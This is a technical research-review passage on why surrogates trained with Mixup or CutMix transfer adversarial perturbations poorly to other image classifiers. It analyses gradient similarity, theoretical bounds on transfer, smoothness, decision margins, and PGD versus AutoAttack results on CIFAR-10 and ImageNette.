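Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, approximated the loss near an image as linear. Under this approximation, a step of length s along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by s‖h‖S, where h is the target's input gradient and S is the gradient similarity. The largest possible rise is s‖h‖. A step along the standard surrogate's gradient produces 14.1% of it and a step along the Mixup surrogate's gradient produces 3.5%, so Mixup cuts the rise to about a quarter.

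PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the formula does not apply exactly. The proportions stay the same if the components of the two gradients behave like correlated normal variables, which is an idealisation. Under that assumption, the two gradients have the same sign at 54.5% of the pixel values when their cosine is 0.141, and at 51.1% when it is 0.035. Of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the standard surrogate would match the sign of the target's gradient at about 138 more than expected by chance, and the Mixup surrogate at about 34 more.

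These small advantages add up because the attack changes all the pixels at once. If the gain per unit of perturbation is a quarter as large, a mixed surrogate should need about four times the budget to match a standard one. On CIFAR-10, Mixup surrogates with a mixing probability of 0.9 roughly matched the standard one when given four times its budget, but CutMix surrogates still fell far short. The estimate is therefore about right for Mixup, if the published cosines come from strong mixing, but too low for CutMix.

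The linear approximation holds only close to the original image, and PGD takes many steps. The gradients of CutMix and Mixup surrogates may change differently over those steps, which the cosine at the original image does not measure.

Demontis and colleagues identified two other influences on transfer, the size of the target's gradient and the variability of the surrogate's loss. They tested their account on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, using models that ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. Surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's produced more successful attacks. The size of the target's gradient cancels out of a comparison between surrogates only if they attack the same target, as they do in the table above.

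This may explain why, as Zhang and colleagues report, a standard ResNet18 surrogate's perturbations fooled a VGG16 target trained with Mixup 69.3% of the time, even though the cosine between the two models' gradients was also very low, at 0.038. For a target trained with label smoothing, the cosine was 0.014 and the success rate 72.3%. Transfer can therefore be high even when the gradients at the original image are nearly perpendicular. Perhaps those targets have larger gradients, or the image lies closer to a point where their answer changes, so a poorly aimed perturbation can still work. Softened labels may also rotate the gradient at the original image, as in the cat example, without making the networks rely on different features. The cosine would then exaggerate how differently the two models behave.

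### A lower bound that gives no guarantee

Some of the theoretical support for gradient similarity comes from a lower bound on the probability that an attack transfers. In 2021, Yang, Li and colleagues, in *TRS*, a different team from the 2022 one, proved the first version. Zhang and colleagues adapted it so that the surrogate and the target could differ in smoothness, and later corrected an error in their proof. The corrected proof gives, for a surrogate F and a target G,

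P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (γF + γG) − [ε(1 + α) − cF(1 − α)]/(ε − cG) − [ε(1 − α)/(ε − cG)] √(2 − 2S)

The terms are as follows:

- 1 − α is the minimum probability that the perturbed image fools the surrogate.
- γF and γG are the error rates of the surrogate and target on clean images.
- ε is the budget, measured here as the total (Euclidean) length of the perturbation. The bound requires it to be larger than cG.
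- S is the lowest gradient similarity on any image, not the average.
- cF and cG are approximately distances. They describe how far a perturbation has to reach along each model's gradient before the model changes its answer.

To calculate the last two, take the lowest loss that the model assigns to any wrong class on the perturbed image, and subtract the loss of the correct class on the clean image. Call the result m. With σ as the upper limit on a model's curvature, and m, σ and ∇ℓ belonging to the model in question,

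cF = min over images of (m − σε²/2)/‖∇ℓ‖  
cG = max over images of (m + σε²/2)/‖∇ℓ‖

A rougher surrogate has a smaller cF and a rougher target a larger cG, and both changes weaken the bound.

The proof starts from the strict definition of transfer, which requires both models to be right on the clean image and wrong on the perturbed one. The probability that at least one of these four conditions fails is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of failing, which accounts for the first two parts of the formula. The proof then bounds the probability that the target is still right after the attack. If the perturbation fools the surrogate, its component along the surrogate's gradient must be at least cF. When the two models' gradients have cosine S, their unit vectors are √(2 − 2S) apart, so a perturbation of length ε that fools the surrogate must have a component of at least cF − ε√(2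 − 2S) along the target's gradient. A final step converts this component into a probability.

To see whether the bound is useful here, take a very favourable case. The attack always fools the surrogate, neither model makes mistakes on clean images, cF has its largest possible value of ε, and cG is zero. The formula then shrinks to

P(transfer) ≥ 1 − √(2 − 2S)

| Gradient similarity S | Lower bound |
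|---|---|
| 0.035 (Mixup) | −0.39 |
| 0.141 (standard) | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 |

A bound of −0.31 rules nothing out, because a probability can't be negative. The standard surrogate's measured success against VGG16 was 71.4%, but the bound would have been equally consistent with zero. Using average cosines also favors the bound, since the lowest cosine on any image must be lower than the average.

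A negative cG would improve the bound, but almost any failed attack prevents one. If the target classifies a perturbed image correctly, every wrong class has a probability of at most one half on that image, so the loss for any wrong class is at least log 2. If the target also gave the correct class a probability above 50% on the clean image, the original loss was below log 2, so m and cG are both positive. A positive cG makes the bound negative for every similarity under 0.5. The bound can therefore be informative at the measured cosines only if the attack fools the target on every image that it had classified correctly with more than 50% confidence.

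Zhang and colleagues observe that the bound has roughly the form C − k√(1 − S), with C and k positive, so greater similarity S raises it. This is correct, but raising the bound from one negative number to another does not show that actual transfer rises.

An upper bound would be more useful for explaining why transfer falls. Yang and colleagues proved one for targeted attacks that contains the factor 1 + √((1 + S̄)/2), where S̄ is the highest similarity on any image. Substituting the two measured averages for S̄ gives 1.755 for the standard surrogate and 1.719 for Mixup, a difference of only 2%. The bound also requires a small perturbation budget and smooth models with limited gradients. Yang and colleagues stress that perpendicular gradients alone do not guarantee low transfer, because two non-smooth models can have decision boundaries very close together even when their gradients are perpendicular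 almost everywhere.

Their training method penalises similar gradients among the members of an ensemble and also makes each member smoother, and it reduced transfer between the members. This is closer to an experiment on gradient similarity than any correlation is, but it can't separate the effect of gradient similarity from that of smoothness.

### Correlations across training methods

The strongest evidence that gradient similarity predicts transfer success comes from Zhang and colleagues, who correlated transfer success with four properties of the surrogate for each target and budget. Over the 24 combinations, the coefficients for gradient similarity range from 0.59 to 0.92. Smoothness comes second, with coefficients from 0.41 to 0.77. The coefficients for clean accuracy stay near zero, as do those for how often the attack fools the surrogate itself, which range from −0.16 to 0.20.

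In their linear regressions, similarity and smoothness together account for 69% to 92% of the variation in success, and adding the other two properties raises that share by at most five percentage points. The table shows three of the eight targets.

| Dataset and target | Budget | Correlation with similarity | Correlation with smoothness | Share explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4/255 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 92% |
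| | 8/255 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 91% |
| | 16/255 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 4/255 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 88% |
| | 8/255 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 77% |
| | 16/255 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 77% |
| ImageNette, DenseNet121 | 4/255 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 82% |
| | 8/255 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 84% |
| | 16/255 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 83% |

On CIFAR-10, similarity becomes a weaker predictor against every target as the budget grows, while smoothness becomes a stronger one. This fits the straight-line argument, since the gradient at the original image is less informative about points further away. For DenseNet121 at 16/255, similarity alone explains only about 34% of the variation. The pattern is less consistent on ImageNette, where the correlation with similarity falls by a tenth for VGG16 and hardly changes for the other three targets.

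The main difficulty in applying these figures to mixing is that they pool surrogates trained with many methods, including Mixup, CutMix, Cutout, label smoothing, adversarial training, several gradient penalties and SAM. A high correlation could come largely from the contrast between surrogates trained with label-changing augmentations and those trained with gradient penalties or SAM, and these two groups differ in other ways that may affect transfer. We therefore cannot tell from the pooled figures how much transfer a Mixup surrogate would regain if its gradients were better aligned with the target's.

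Even with a correlation of 0.88 between similarity and success, similarity can fail to distinguish two particular methods, as it does with Mixup and CutMix against VGG16, so some caution is warranted. Analysing each method separately would help. Five mixing probabilities with three seeds each give 15 surrogates per method on each dataset, enough for a rough check of whether, within a method, surrogates with lower cosines also transfer worse. Zhang and colleagues do not report such an analysis.

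### Later uses and rivals of gradient similarity

Since 2023, researchers have continued to use gradient similarity, but mostly to choose or compare models rather than to explain the effect of mixing. *RobustBlack* (2024) applied it to defended ImageNet models, averaging the cosine between gradients over 1,000 images for each pair of surrogate and target. Robust targets aligned better with robust surrogates than with standard ones, even when the architectures and sizes were very different. This is consistent with the idea that networks trained on similar data have similar gradients. The paper uses the result to help explain why its attacks became less effective against standard models when adapted to a defended surrogate. However, this explanation was proposed after the fact, and how a model is trained affects much besides its gradient direction.

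For attacks on object detectors, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses the same cosine to choose surrogates whose gradients differ from one another. A greedy algorithm picks the most diverse set from a pool of candidates. An attacker who optimises against the whole set at once is less likely to exploit a quirk of any single model. Low similarity among surrogates can thus be useful, even though low similarity between a surrogate and its target is not. This benefit comes from combining surrogates, so it gives no reason to prefer a Mixup surrogate used alone.

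*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends choosing surrogates by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' internal activations instead of their input gradients. It advises organisations to test a model against more than two surrogates, including at least one with high CKA similarity to the model and at least one with low similarity. This is meant to cover a range of possible attackers, and it leaves open whether CKA would predict the loss of transfer from mixing better than the cosine similarity of gradients does.

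*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) stays closer to the gradient but reduces it to a map with three possible values per pixel, using a threshold of 10⁻⁵. It computes the similarity of these maps on 100 images that all the models classify correctly. Its reasoning is that a surrogate with too many sensitive pixels may produce a perturbation that relies on areas the target smooths over or ignores. The cosine similarity between the gradients falls in that case, but it also falls when the target is sensitive to those pixels and its gradient has the opposite sign at some of them. For example, if the surrogate gradient over four pixels is (1, 1, 1, 1), target gradients of (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, −1) both give a cosine of 0.5. With the first target, changing the last three pixels doesn't help the attack, while with the second, changing the last pixel works against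 it.

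## Do flatter gradients or changed decision margins explain the loss?

Flatter gradients probably do not explain the loss. In theory, Mixup and CutMix both penalise large input gradients. But surrogates trained with an explicit penalty on the input gradient transfer better than standard ones, so such a penalty should help the attacker. Zhang and colleagues also found in 2023 that mixing mostly made CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth. It had no consistent effect on smoothness on ImageNette, where transfer fell by about as much.

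Mixing might instead change the decision margin, the distance from an image to the nearest point where the surrogate's prediction changes. Tiny perturbations fool some models trained on mixed images more easily than they fool standard models, which suggests narrower margins. Narrower margins might reduce transfer, but this is only a conjecture.

### Why Mixup acts as a gradient penalty

The derivation comes from Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (a third team with a lead author of that name). They showed that Mixup is equivalent to ordinary training on images that have moved towards other images but kept their own labels:

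1. The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label. A blend labelled 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog therefore has the same average loss as a blend that gets the label "cat" with probability 0.7 and "dog" with probability 0.3.
2. Call the image that supplies the label x and the other image r. The label now always belongs to x. An image with a large weight is more likely to supply the label, so the weight of x tends to be large.
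3. Let a be the weight of r. The blend is x + a(r − x), which is the image x moved a fraction a of the way towards r.

With Beta(1, 1), the setting in the 2023 transfer study, all weights are initially equally likely. After step 2, the weight λ of the labelled image has density 2λ, so the average of a is 1/3 and the average of a² is 1/6. Mixup therefore moves each training image an average of a third of the way towards another image and leaves its label unchanged.

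The next step is to expand the loss to second order in a:

ℓ(x + a(r − x)) ≈ ℓ(x) + a ∇ℓ · (r − x) + (a²/2) (r − x)ᵀ ∇²ℓ (r − x)

The usual normalisation makes the pixel values average zero over the data set, so r averages zero too. Averaging over a and r gives

Mixup loss ≈ ℓ − (1/3) ∇ℓ · x + (1/12) E[(r − x)ᵀ ∇²ℓ (r − x)]

The gradient penalty is inside the last term. With only two classes, let f be the network's score for class 1, p the probability it assigns to that class, and y the label, either 0 or 1. Then ∇ℓ = (p − y)∇f, and the Hessian of the loss has two parts:

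∇²ℓ = p(1 − p) ∇f ∇fᵀ + (p − y) ∇²f

The first part contributes

(1/12) p(1 − p) E[(∇f · (r − x))²]

to the Mixup loss. This is never negative, and it grows with the square of how fast the score changes on the way from x to r. The second part depends on the curvature of the score itself. In a network made of ReLU units and max pooling, the score is linear in pieces, so this curvature is zero almost everywhere.

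These coefficients assume that training mixes every image. At a mixing probability of 0.1, all the added terms are a tenth as large.

### How the CutMix penalty differs

Park, Yun and Chun (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, extended the derivation to any way of combining two images with a mask. For a fixed λ, the expectation in the gradient penalty, together with the factor a², becomes a sum over pairs of pixels j and k:

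Σ w(j, k) · ∂f/∂x(j) · ∂f/∂x(k) · E[(r(j) − x(j)) (r(k) − x(k))]

Only the weight w(j, k) depends on the method. Mixup gives every pair the same weight, (1 − λ)². CutMix weights each pair by the probability that both pixels lie inside the pasted rectangle, which is high for neighbours and zero for pixels too far apart to both fit in it.

Take λ = 0.7 and a 32-by-32 image, where the rectangle has sides of about 17.5 pixels:

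| Horizontal distance between the pixels | Mixup weight | CutMix weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same pixel) | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 18 or more | 0.09 | 0 |

*The CutMix weights are averages over all positions in the image, for a rectangle that lies wholly inside it.*

The entry for a single pixel, averaged over the weights that follow from Beta(1, 1), is 1/3 with CutMix and 1/6 with Mixup. CutMix therefore penalises a large derivative at any one pixel twice as strongly as Mixup does. If flat gradients harmed transfer, this would explain why CutMix surrogates do worse than Mixup surrogates.

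Park and colleagues tested the prediction on networks trained on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. For each distance, they took the largest product of the derivatives at two pixels that far apart. In the CutMix network, these products were small at short distances, as predicted. They normalised the values, so the result is better evidence of how the products vary with distance than of how large the gradients are overall.

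The difference in weights may also affect accuracy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, CutMix was 6.1 percentage points more accurate than Mixup when the training crops kept objects small, and 0.7 points less accurate when they made objects large. Park and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that relations between nearby pixels matter more for small objects.

### Where the theory stops working

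Both teams found the second-order approximation close to the true loss on "two moons", an artificial data set with two numbers per example. But the approximation can be very inaccurate once a network becomes very confident.

Suppose there are just two training images of one pixel each, x = 1 in class 1 and x = −1 in class 0, and the score is f = kx. With Beta(1, 1), the true and approximate Mixup losses are:

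| Slope k | Confidence in the correct class | True Mixup loss | Approximate Mixup loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.440 | 0.436 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.458 | 0.001 |

The approximate penalty contains the factor p(1 − p), which goes to zero as the network's confidence approaches 100%, so a steep enough score would make the whole penalty disappear. But too steep a score increases the true loss, because many blends land on the wrong side of the boundary, where a steep score gives confident wrong predictions. The true loss is lowest at a slope of about 3.5, where confidence on the two training images is 97%. Ordinary training on the same data would keep increasing the slope indefinitely. In this example, Mixup limits confidence but leaves the boundary at x = 0.

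CutMix is even further from the small steps that the expansion assumes, since it replaces every pixel inside the rectangle. For their check, Park and colleagues used a simplified CutMix that replaces each of the two inputs at random, which gives little evidence about the effect of pasting a patch into a photograph.

Even if the expansion is accurate, the penalty covers only the directions that lead from one training image to another. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to brighten and darken together, so a typical difference between two images might be (10, 10) at two adjacent pixels. A score with gradient (4, −4) does not change in that direction and incurs no penalty. But an attacker who brightens the first pixel by one level and darkens the second by one changes the score by 8. A Mixup network could therefore keep this penalty low and still have large gradients in the directions that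 attacks use.

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues connect the penalty to adversarial perturbations by proving that the approximate Mixup loss is at least as large as an approximate worst-case loss within a small Euclidean distance of each training example. If the first loss is small, the second must be small too. With Beta(1, 1), the distance is R/3 times the length of the shortest training input, where R is the smallest absolute cosine between an input and the gradient of the score at that input. In an experiment on 100 artificial ten-dimensional points, R was 0.061 after training, which gives a distance of about 2% of that length. The theorem assumes two classes and a network with zero training error. Zhang and colleagues claim protection only against small attacks, which are usually single-step, and leave PGD to future work.

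Even a stronger theorem of this kind would not predict a loss of transfer, because a slightly robust surrogate is usually a better one. In the 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues trained some surrogates on mildly perturbed images. Perturbations crafted on these surrogates fooled the ResNet50 target 87.8% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the standard surrogate. Training on larger perturbations reduced transfer again. They attribute the rise to a quick gain in smoothness, and the later fall to the surrogate's gradients continuing to diverge from the target's after smoothness levels off.

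### Small gradients, low curvature and low confidence

People use "flat" for several properties that need not go together. The loss can have a small gradient at an image, or low curvature there, which is what smoothness measures. The network's output probabilities can also be flat, meaning that they are spread across classes. Park and colleagues also relate the Mixup penalty to a fourth property, flatness with respect to the network's weights, which SAM optimizes for.

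With two classes and a piecewise linear score f, simple formulas connect the first three quantities. If the model gives probability p to the correct class of a correctly classified image, the loss gradient has length (1 − p)‖∇f‖ and the largest curvature of the loss is p(1 − p)‖∇f‖².

| Confidence p | Slope of the score, ‖∇f‖ | Length of the loss gradient | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
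| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The first two networks have equally steep scores, but the second, which is less confident, has a loss gradient 100 times as large and about 90 times the loss curvature. The third is also less confident than the first, but its score is so much flatter that its loss curvature is slightly lower than the first's.

A PGD attack on any of the three would take the same path, because the loss gradient is always a multiple of ∇f and PGD uses only the sign of each component. If the gradient at three pixels is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1), the attack moves them by (α, −α, α). It would move them by the same amounts if every component were a million times smaller. A small gradient therefore does not weaken the attack, provided the computer can still represent it.

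That condition matters for very confident networks. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 when the correct class's score leads the others by about 17. Software that computes the loss gradient from the probabilities then loses the part that comes from the correct class. At a lead of roughly 100, the probabilities of the wrong classes also round to zero, so the whole gradient vanishes and PGD has no direction to follow.

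Vanishing gradients are unlikely to explain the loss of transfer. They are more likely in a standard surrogate than in a mixed one, because mixed labels discourage extreme confidence. AutoAttack also still transfers worse from mixed surrogates, even though it uses a scale-independent loss.

With more than two classes, confidence can also affect the attack's direction, as in the earlier cat example, and that direction can shift as the attack changes the probabilities. High curvature may make PGD change direction, but it doesn't have to, as the two-class case shows.

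### What happened to measured smoothness

Zhang and colleagues measured the average dominant eigenvalue of the loss Hessian for surrogates trained at all five strengths of each augmentation, with three seeds each. On CIFAR-10, Mixup, CutMix and Cutout mostly increased this eigenvalue, making the surrogates rougher, but it did not rise steadily with augmentation strength. On ImageNette, the results were erratic and varied widely between seeds.

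Rougher surrogates could explain some of the loss on CIFAR-10, since smoothness and transfer are correlated. But on ImageNette, transfer was lower at the highest mixing probability than at the lowest, while smoothness followed no clear trend, so the loss can occur without a consistent change in smoothness.

Label smoothing made surrogates smoother on both data sets, and stronger smoothing had a larger effect. But these surrogates transferred worse than standard ones. On ImageNette at 16/255, their success rate against VGG16 was 27.6% at the mildest setting and 20.0% at the strongest, about as low as for CutMix at a mixing probability of 0.9. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a drop in gradient similarity, which can outweigh the benefit of smoothness.

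Explicit gradient penalties had the opposite effect on transfer. Zhang and colleagues tried two that act on the pixels. One adds the length of the loss gradient to the training loss, and the other adds the size of the gradients of all the class scores. Both made the surrogates much smoother. These are the untargeted success rates with PGD:

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, DenseNet121, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, VGG16, 8/255 | ImageNette, VGG16, 16/255 |
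|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.7% | 71.4% | 61.7% |
| Mixup, 0.9 | 22.8% | 27.6% | 29.3% |
| CutMix, 0.9 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 19.3% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 63.7% | 93.2% | 94.7% |
| Penalty on the score gradients | 84.1% | 91.3% | 95.0% |

One exception is in the first column, where the penalty on the loss gradient reduced transfer to DenseNet121 by 7 points at the smallest budget. Smoothness helps less when the attack can't move far, so the harm from an imperfect direction may outweigh the benefit of a steady gradient. Even then, attacks from the penalised surrogate transferred almost three times as often as those from the Mixup one.

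If Mixup acted mainly as a gradient penalty, its surrogates should have been smoother and better at transferring, like the penalised ones, but they were neither. The derivation correctly describes one term of the Mixup loss when the steps are small enough, but not the effect of training these networks on full-sized blends.

Smoother surrogates do not always transfer better. The two pixel penalties produced smoother surrogates than SAM, but in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, SAM transferred better than the penalty on the loss gradient in all 12 combinations of target and budget. On ImageNette, the penalty did better in 10 of 12.

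### Is the comparison of curvature fair?

The comparison with the standard surrogate may make the mixed surrogates look rougher than they are. Zhang and colleagues describe estimating smoothness on a sample of the training data, and their standard CIFAR-10 surrogate probably classifies nearly all of those images with very high confidence. At that confidence, the factor p(1 − p) makes the curvature tiny however steep the scores are. A mixed surrogate with equally steep scores but lower confidence would have a larger eigenvalue, as in the second row of the earlier table.

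Label smoothing also lowers confidence, but its surrogates were smoother, so low confidence doesn't always produce a high eigenvalue. Perhaps label smoothing flattened the scores enough to compensate and mixing did not. The published measurements can't settle this, because a single eigenvalue combines a network's confidence with the steepness and curvature of its scores.

A fairer test would divide each surrogate's scores by a constant, chosen to give all the surrogates the same average confidence, and then measure curvature again. This rescaling changes no predictions. Using images outside the training set would also help, because even the standard surrogate is less certain about them. To explain transfer, it would be better still to run PGD and record how far the gradient turns from one round to the next. The gradient's direction matters to the attacker, whereas the eigenvalue also includes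 changes in the gradient's length, which PGD discards.

### How mixing could widen or narrow the margin

Margins avoid the problem of scale. Let z(y) be the score of the correct class and z(k) the score of the closest competitor. To first order, the distance to the boundary between them is the gap in scores divided by how fast that gap can shrink:

margin ≈ (z(y) − z(k)) / ‖∇(z(y) − z(k))‖

With several classes, the margin is the smallest ratio of the score gap to the size of its gradient over all the wrong classes. If the gap is 6 and its gradient over two pixels is (3, 4), the gradient's length is 5 and the margin is 6/5 = 1.2 in Euclidean distance. When the budget limits the change to each pixel separately, the divisor is the sum of the absolute components, 3 + 4 = 7, and the margin is about 0.86. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes the network far more confident but doesn't change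 the margin, because the gap and the gradient both grow tenfold.

Mixed labels tend to reduce the score gap. What happens to the margin depends on whether the slope falls by more or by less:

| Hypothetical surrogate | Score gap | Slope of the gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Mixed, with a much flatter score | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Mixed, with a somewhat flatter score | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

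Both mixed surrogates have the same confidence, about 98% with two classes, and flatter scores than the standard surrogate. But one has a wider margin and the other a narrower one, so neither confidence nor gradient size shows whether the margin widened or narrowed.

Mixup may widen margins along the line between two training images, since it favours a boundary near the halfway point. But the nearest boundary usually lies in another direction, where the blended images provide little or no training data.

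### How easily are mixed-image models fooled directly?

White-box robustness, meaning resistance to attacks computed on the model itself, gives indirect evidence about margins. If a change of at most 1/255 per pixel fools a model on an image it had classified correctly, the margin at that image is no more than 1/255.

Eghbalzadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at ten mixing probabilities from 0.1 to 1, with three runs each. They attacked the networks using PGD with a budget of 1/255, and with a Euclidean budget of 0.1. Small budgets suit this question because at larger ones PGD fools almost any undefended network, and the differences between networks disappear.

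Networks trained with Mixup or CutMix as the only augmentation were considerably easier to fool than networks trained without augmentation, and the effect grew with the mixing probability. CutMix also improved clean accuracy, so mistakes on clean inputs do not explain its higher error under attack. Mixup slightly lowered clean accuracy.

Adding classical augmentation, a random combination of rotations, colour changes and horizontal flips, changed the result. Networks trained with both classical augmentation and mixing were harder to fool than those trained with no augmentation. But classical augmentation without mixing improved robustness more, so mixing appears to have reduced robustness here too. This second comparison is probably the relevant one for the 2023 transfer study, because that study's standard ResNet18 surrogate reached 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would be unusually high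 without at least cropping and flipping.

Earlier papers reported that Mixup and CutMix make networks more robust. Eghbalzadeh and colleagues point out that these papers always combined mixing with classical augmentation and usually tested only one mixing probability. The choice of attack may also matter. In 2020, for example, Zhang and colleagues found that a Mixup network resisted FGSM better than a standard one on photographs of house numbers. A network with a rough loss can look robust to FGSM, which takes a single step, but weak against PGD, which takes several and can change direction between them.

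Saturation could also distort the PGD results, since vanishing gradients might make the network without augmentation seem harder to fool than it is. Eghbalzadeh and colleagues also made a measurement that avoids this problem because it requires no gradients. They added random noise of a fixed size to each image and counted how often the prediction changed. The networks that PGD fooled more often also changed their predictions more often under noise, and more mixing made Mixup networks worse on both measures. However, random noise is a weak test. It changed no more than about 1% of predictions on CIFAR-10, so the results mostly concern images that were already very close to a boundary.

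They also looked for a cause in the training images. They used a separate network's features to compare augmented images with two reference sets. One set was built from patterns that a robust network relies on, and the other from patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people. Mixup and CutMix images were the closest to the second set. This may be why networks trained on them are easier to fool, but comparing images does not show what the networks learned from them.

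### Would a narrower margin reduce transfer?

A link between margins and transfer remains a conjecture. Eghbalzadeh and colleagues did not test transfer attacks, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure margins in their 2023 study. Their lower bound on transfer contains a quantity resembling the surrogate's margin, but the bound is too weak to predict anything at the similarities they measured.

A first-order estimate of whether an attack transfers doesn't involve the surrogate's own margin, which suggests that this margin may not matter much. A step of length s along the surrogate's gradient moves the image about sS towards the target's boundary, where S is the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients. The step fools the target when sS exceeds the target's margin. If the target's margin is 0.1, the attack needs a step of 0.71 with the standard surrogate's cosine of 0.141, but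 2.9 with the Mixup surrogate's cosine of 0.035. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 allows a total length of at most 1.74, so the first attack succeeds and the second fails.

A narrow margin could still be linked to the loss of transfer in two ways. Some attacks stop as soon as they fool the surrogate, and a narrow margin would make them stop after a smaller perturbation, which is less likely to reach the target's boundary. This would not apply to PGD as described earlier, which runs for a set number of rounds. The narrow margin could also be a symptom of the surrogate relying on fine patterns that other networks don't use. Small changes to those patterns would fool the surrogate, and its gradient would point towards them and away from anything the target responds to. Margin and transfer would then fall together, but the gradient's direction would cause the loss of transfer.

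Distinguishing these possibilities would not require training new models, because Zhang and colleagues released theirs. Someone could measure the margins of the standard, Mixup and CutMix surrogates on the same images and check whether margin predicts transfer among surrogates with similar cosines. Mixup and CutMix would be a good first comparison, because their cosines with VGG16 are nearly equal but CutMix transfers worse.

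## Can a stronger attack recover the lost transfer?

A stronger attack recovers some of the lost transfer, but only on CIFAR-10 and mostly at the largest perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues repeated their PGD tests with AutoAttack. At a budget of 16/255 against the ResNet50 target, the success rate rose from 49.9% to 64.1% for Mixup surrogates and from 29.4% to 44.4% for CutMix surrogates, both at a mixing probability of 0.9. For the standard surrogate, the success rate fell from 92.8% to 83.2%.

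The gap between the standard and Mixup surrogates therefore shrank from 42.9 points to 19.1, but about two fifths of that reduction came from the standard surrogate's decline. An attacker who used the better attack for each surrogate would still do 28.7 points better with the standard surrogate than with Mixup, and 48.4 points better than with CutMix.

A perturbation that fools an undefended target nearly always exists within a budget this large, regardless of the surrogate. Transfer depends on whether the attack finds one by following the surrogate's loss. The gains with AutoAttack suggest that attacks on mixed surrogates can find some transferable perturbations that PGD misses, but they don't show whether a better attack could find the rest.

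### PGD and AutoAttack at three budgets

These are the untargeted success rates against the VGG16 target on CIFAR-10, with each cell giving PGD first and AutoAttack second:

| Surrogate | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.3% → 30.1% | 71.4% → 54.5% | 90.6% → 81.0% |
| Mixup, 0.9 | 15.5% → 15.7% | 27.6% → 28.6% | 49.1% → 60.5% |
| CutMix, 0.9 | 10.8% → 10.4% | 15.7% → 17.5% | 28.6% → 41.5% |

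The stronger attack recovers almost no transfer at 4/255, and at 8/255 it gains 1.0 to 4.2 points across the four targets. The gains at 16/255 are much larger than the error bars, which are at most 2 points for these mixed surrogates.

AutoAttack is a stronger test of a model's own robustness than plain PGD, but its attacks transferred less well from the standard surrogate at every budget. At 16/255, its average success rate over the four targets was 84.9%, while PGD reached 81.1% with half that budget.

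On ImageNette, AutoAttack recovered none of the lost transfer. At 16/255, the average for the standard surrogate rose slightly, from 59.1% to 60.3%, while the averages for the Mixup and CutMix surrogates fell from 25.4% to 22.5% and from 16.6% to 14.5%, respectively. Any explanation of the gains on CIFAR-10 has to account for their absence on ImageNette.

### What might AutoAttack be doing differently?

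AutoAttack differs from plain PGD in its step sizes, its second loss function and its two extra attacks. Depending on the implementation, it may also stop attacking an image once that image fools the surrogate.

Stopping as soon as an image fools the surrogate leaves part of the budget unused, which could explain why the standard surrogate did worse. If the steps didn't grow with the budget, success would hardly depend on it, yet the standard surrogate's average success with AutoAttack rose from 42.9% at 4/255 to 84.9% at 16/255. The explanation could still hold if the steps do grow with the budget, since even the first image to fool the surrogate would have a larger perturbation. But early stopping doesn't readily explain why the mixed surrogates improved, or why the standard surrogate lost nothing on ImageNette.

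Step size could explain the improvement if the mixed surrogates' losses have many small peaks. PGD with short steps might get stuck on one of them, while an attack that starts with long steps would pass over it. Mixing did mostly make the CIFAR-10 surrogates rougher. But so did Cutout, and Cutout surrogates did worse with AutoAttack. Label smoothing made surrogates smoother, and they did better. The averages over the four CIFAR-10 targets at 16/255 follow the training labels more closely than they follow smoothness:

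| Surrogate | Training labels | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One-hot | 93.8% | 84.9% |
| Cutout, largest patches | One-hot | 86.2% | 74.7% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | One-hot | 99.8% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, 0.1 | One in ten mixed | 80.5% | 76.5% |
| CutMix, 0.1 | One in ten mixed | 67.1% | 67.4% |
| Mixup, 0.9 | Nine in ten mixed | 54.1% | 67.3% |
| CutMix, 0.9 | Nine in ten mixed | 30.4% | 45.9% |
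| Label smoothing, mildest | All softened | 65.4% | 79.3% |
| Label smoothing, strongest | All softened | 69.0% | 75.9% |

The loss function is therefore a better candidate than roughness. In a ten-class network, the mildest label smoothing gives the correct class 90% and each wrong class about 1.1%. If the network reproduces those labels, an image it classifies as a typical member of a wrong class still gets about 1.1% for its true class. The cross-entropy is then −log 0.011, or about 4.5, and moving the image further into the wrong class doesn't raise it. On a standard network, the true-class probability can fall to one in a million, where the loss is 13.8, and keep falling. On the smoothed network, PGD may therefore reach a point where the loss is nearly flat with much of its budget unused, which would matter most when the budget is large. Mixed labels could have a similar but less regular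 effect.

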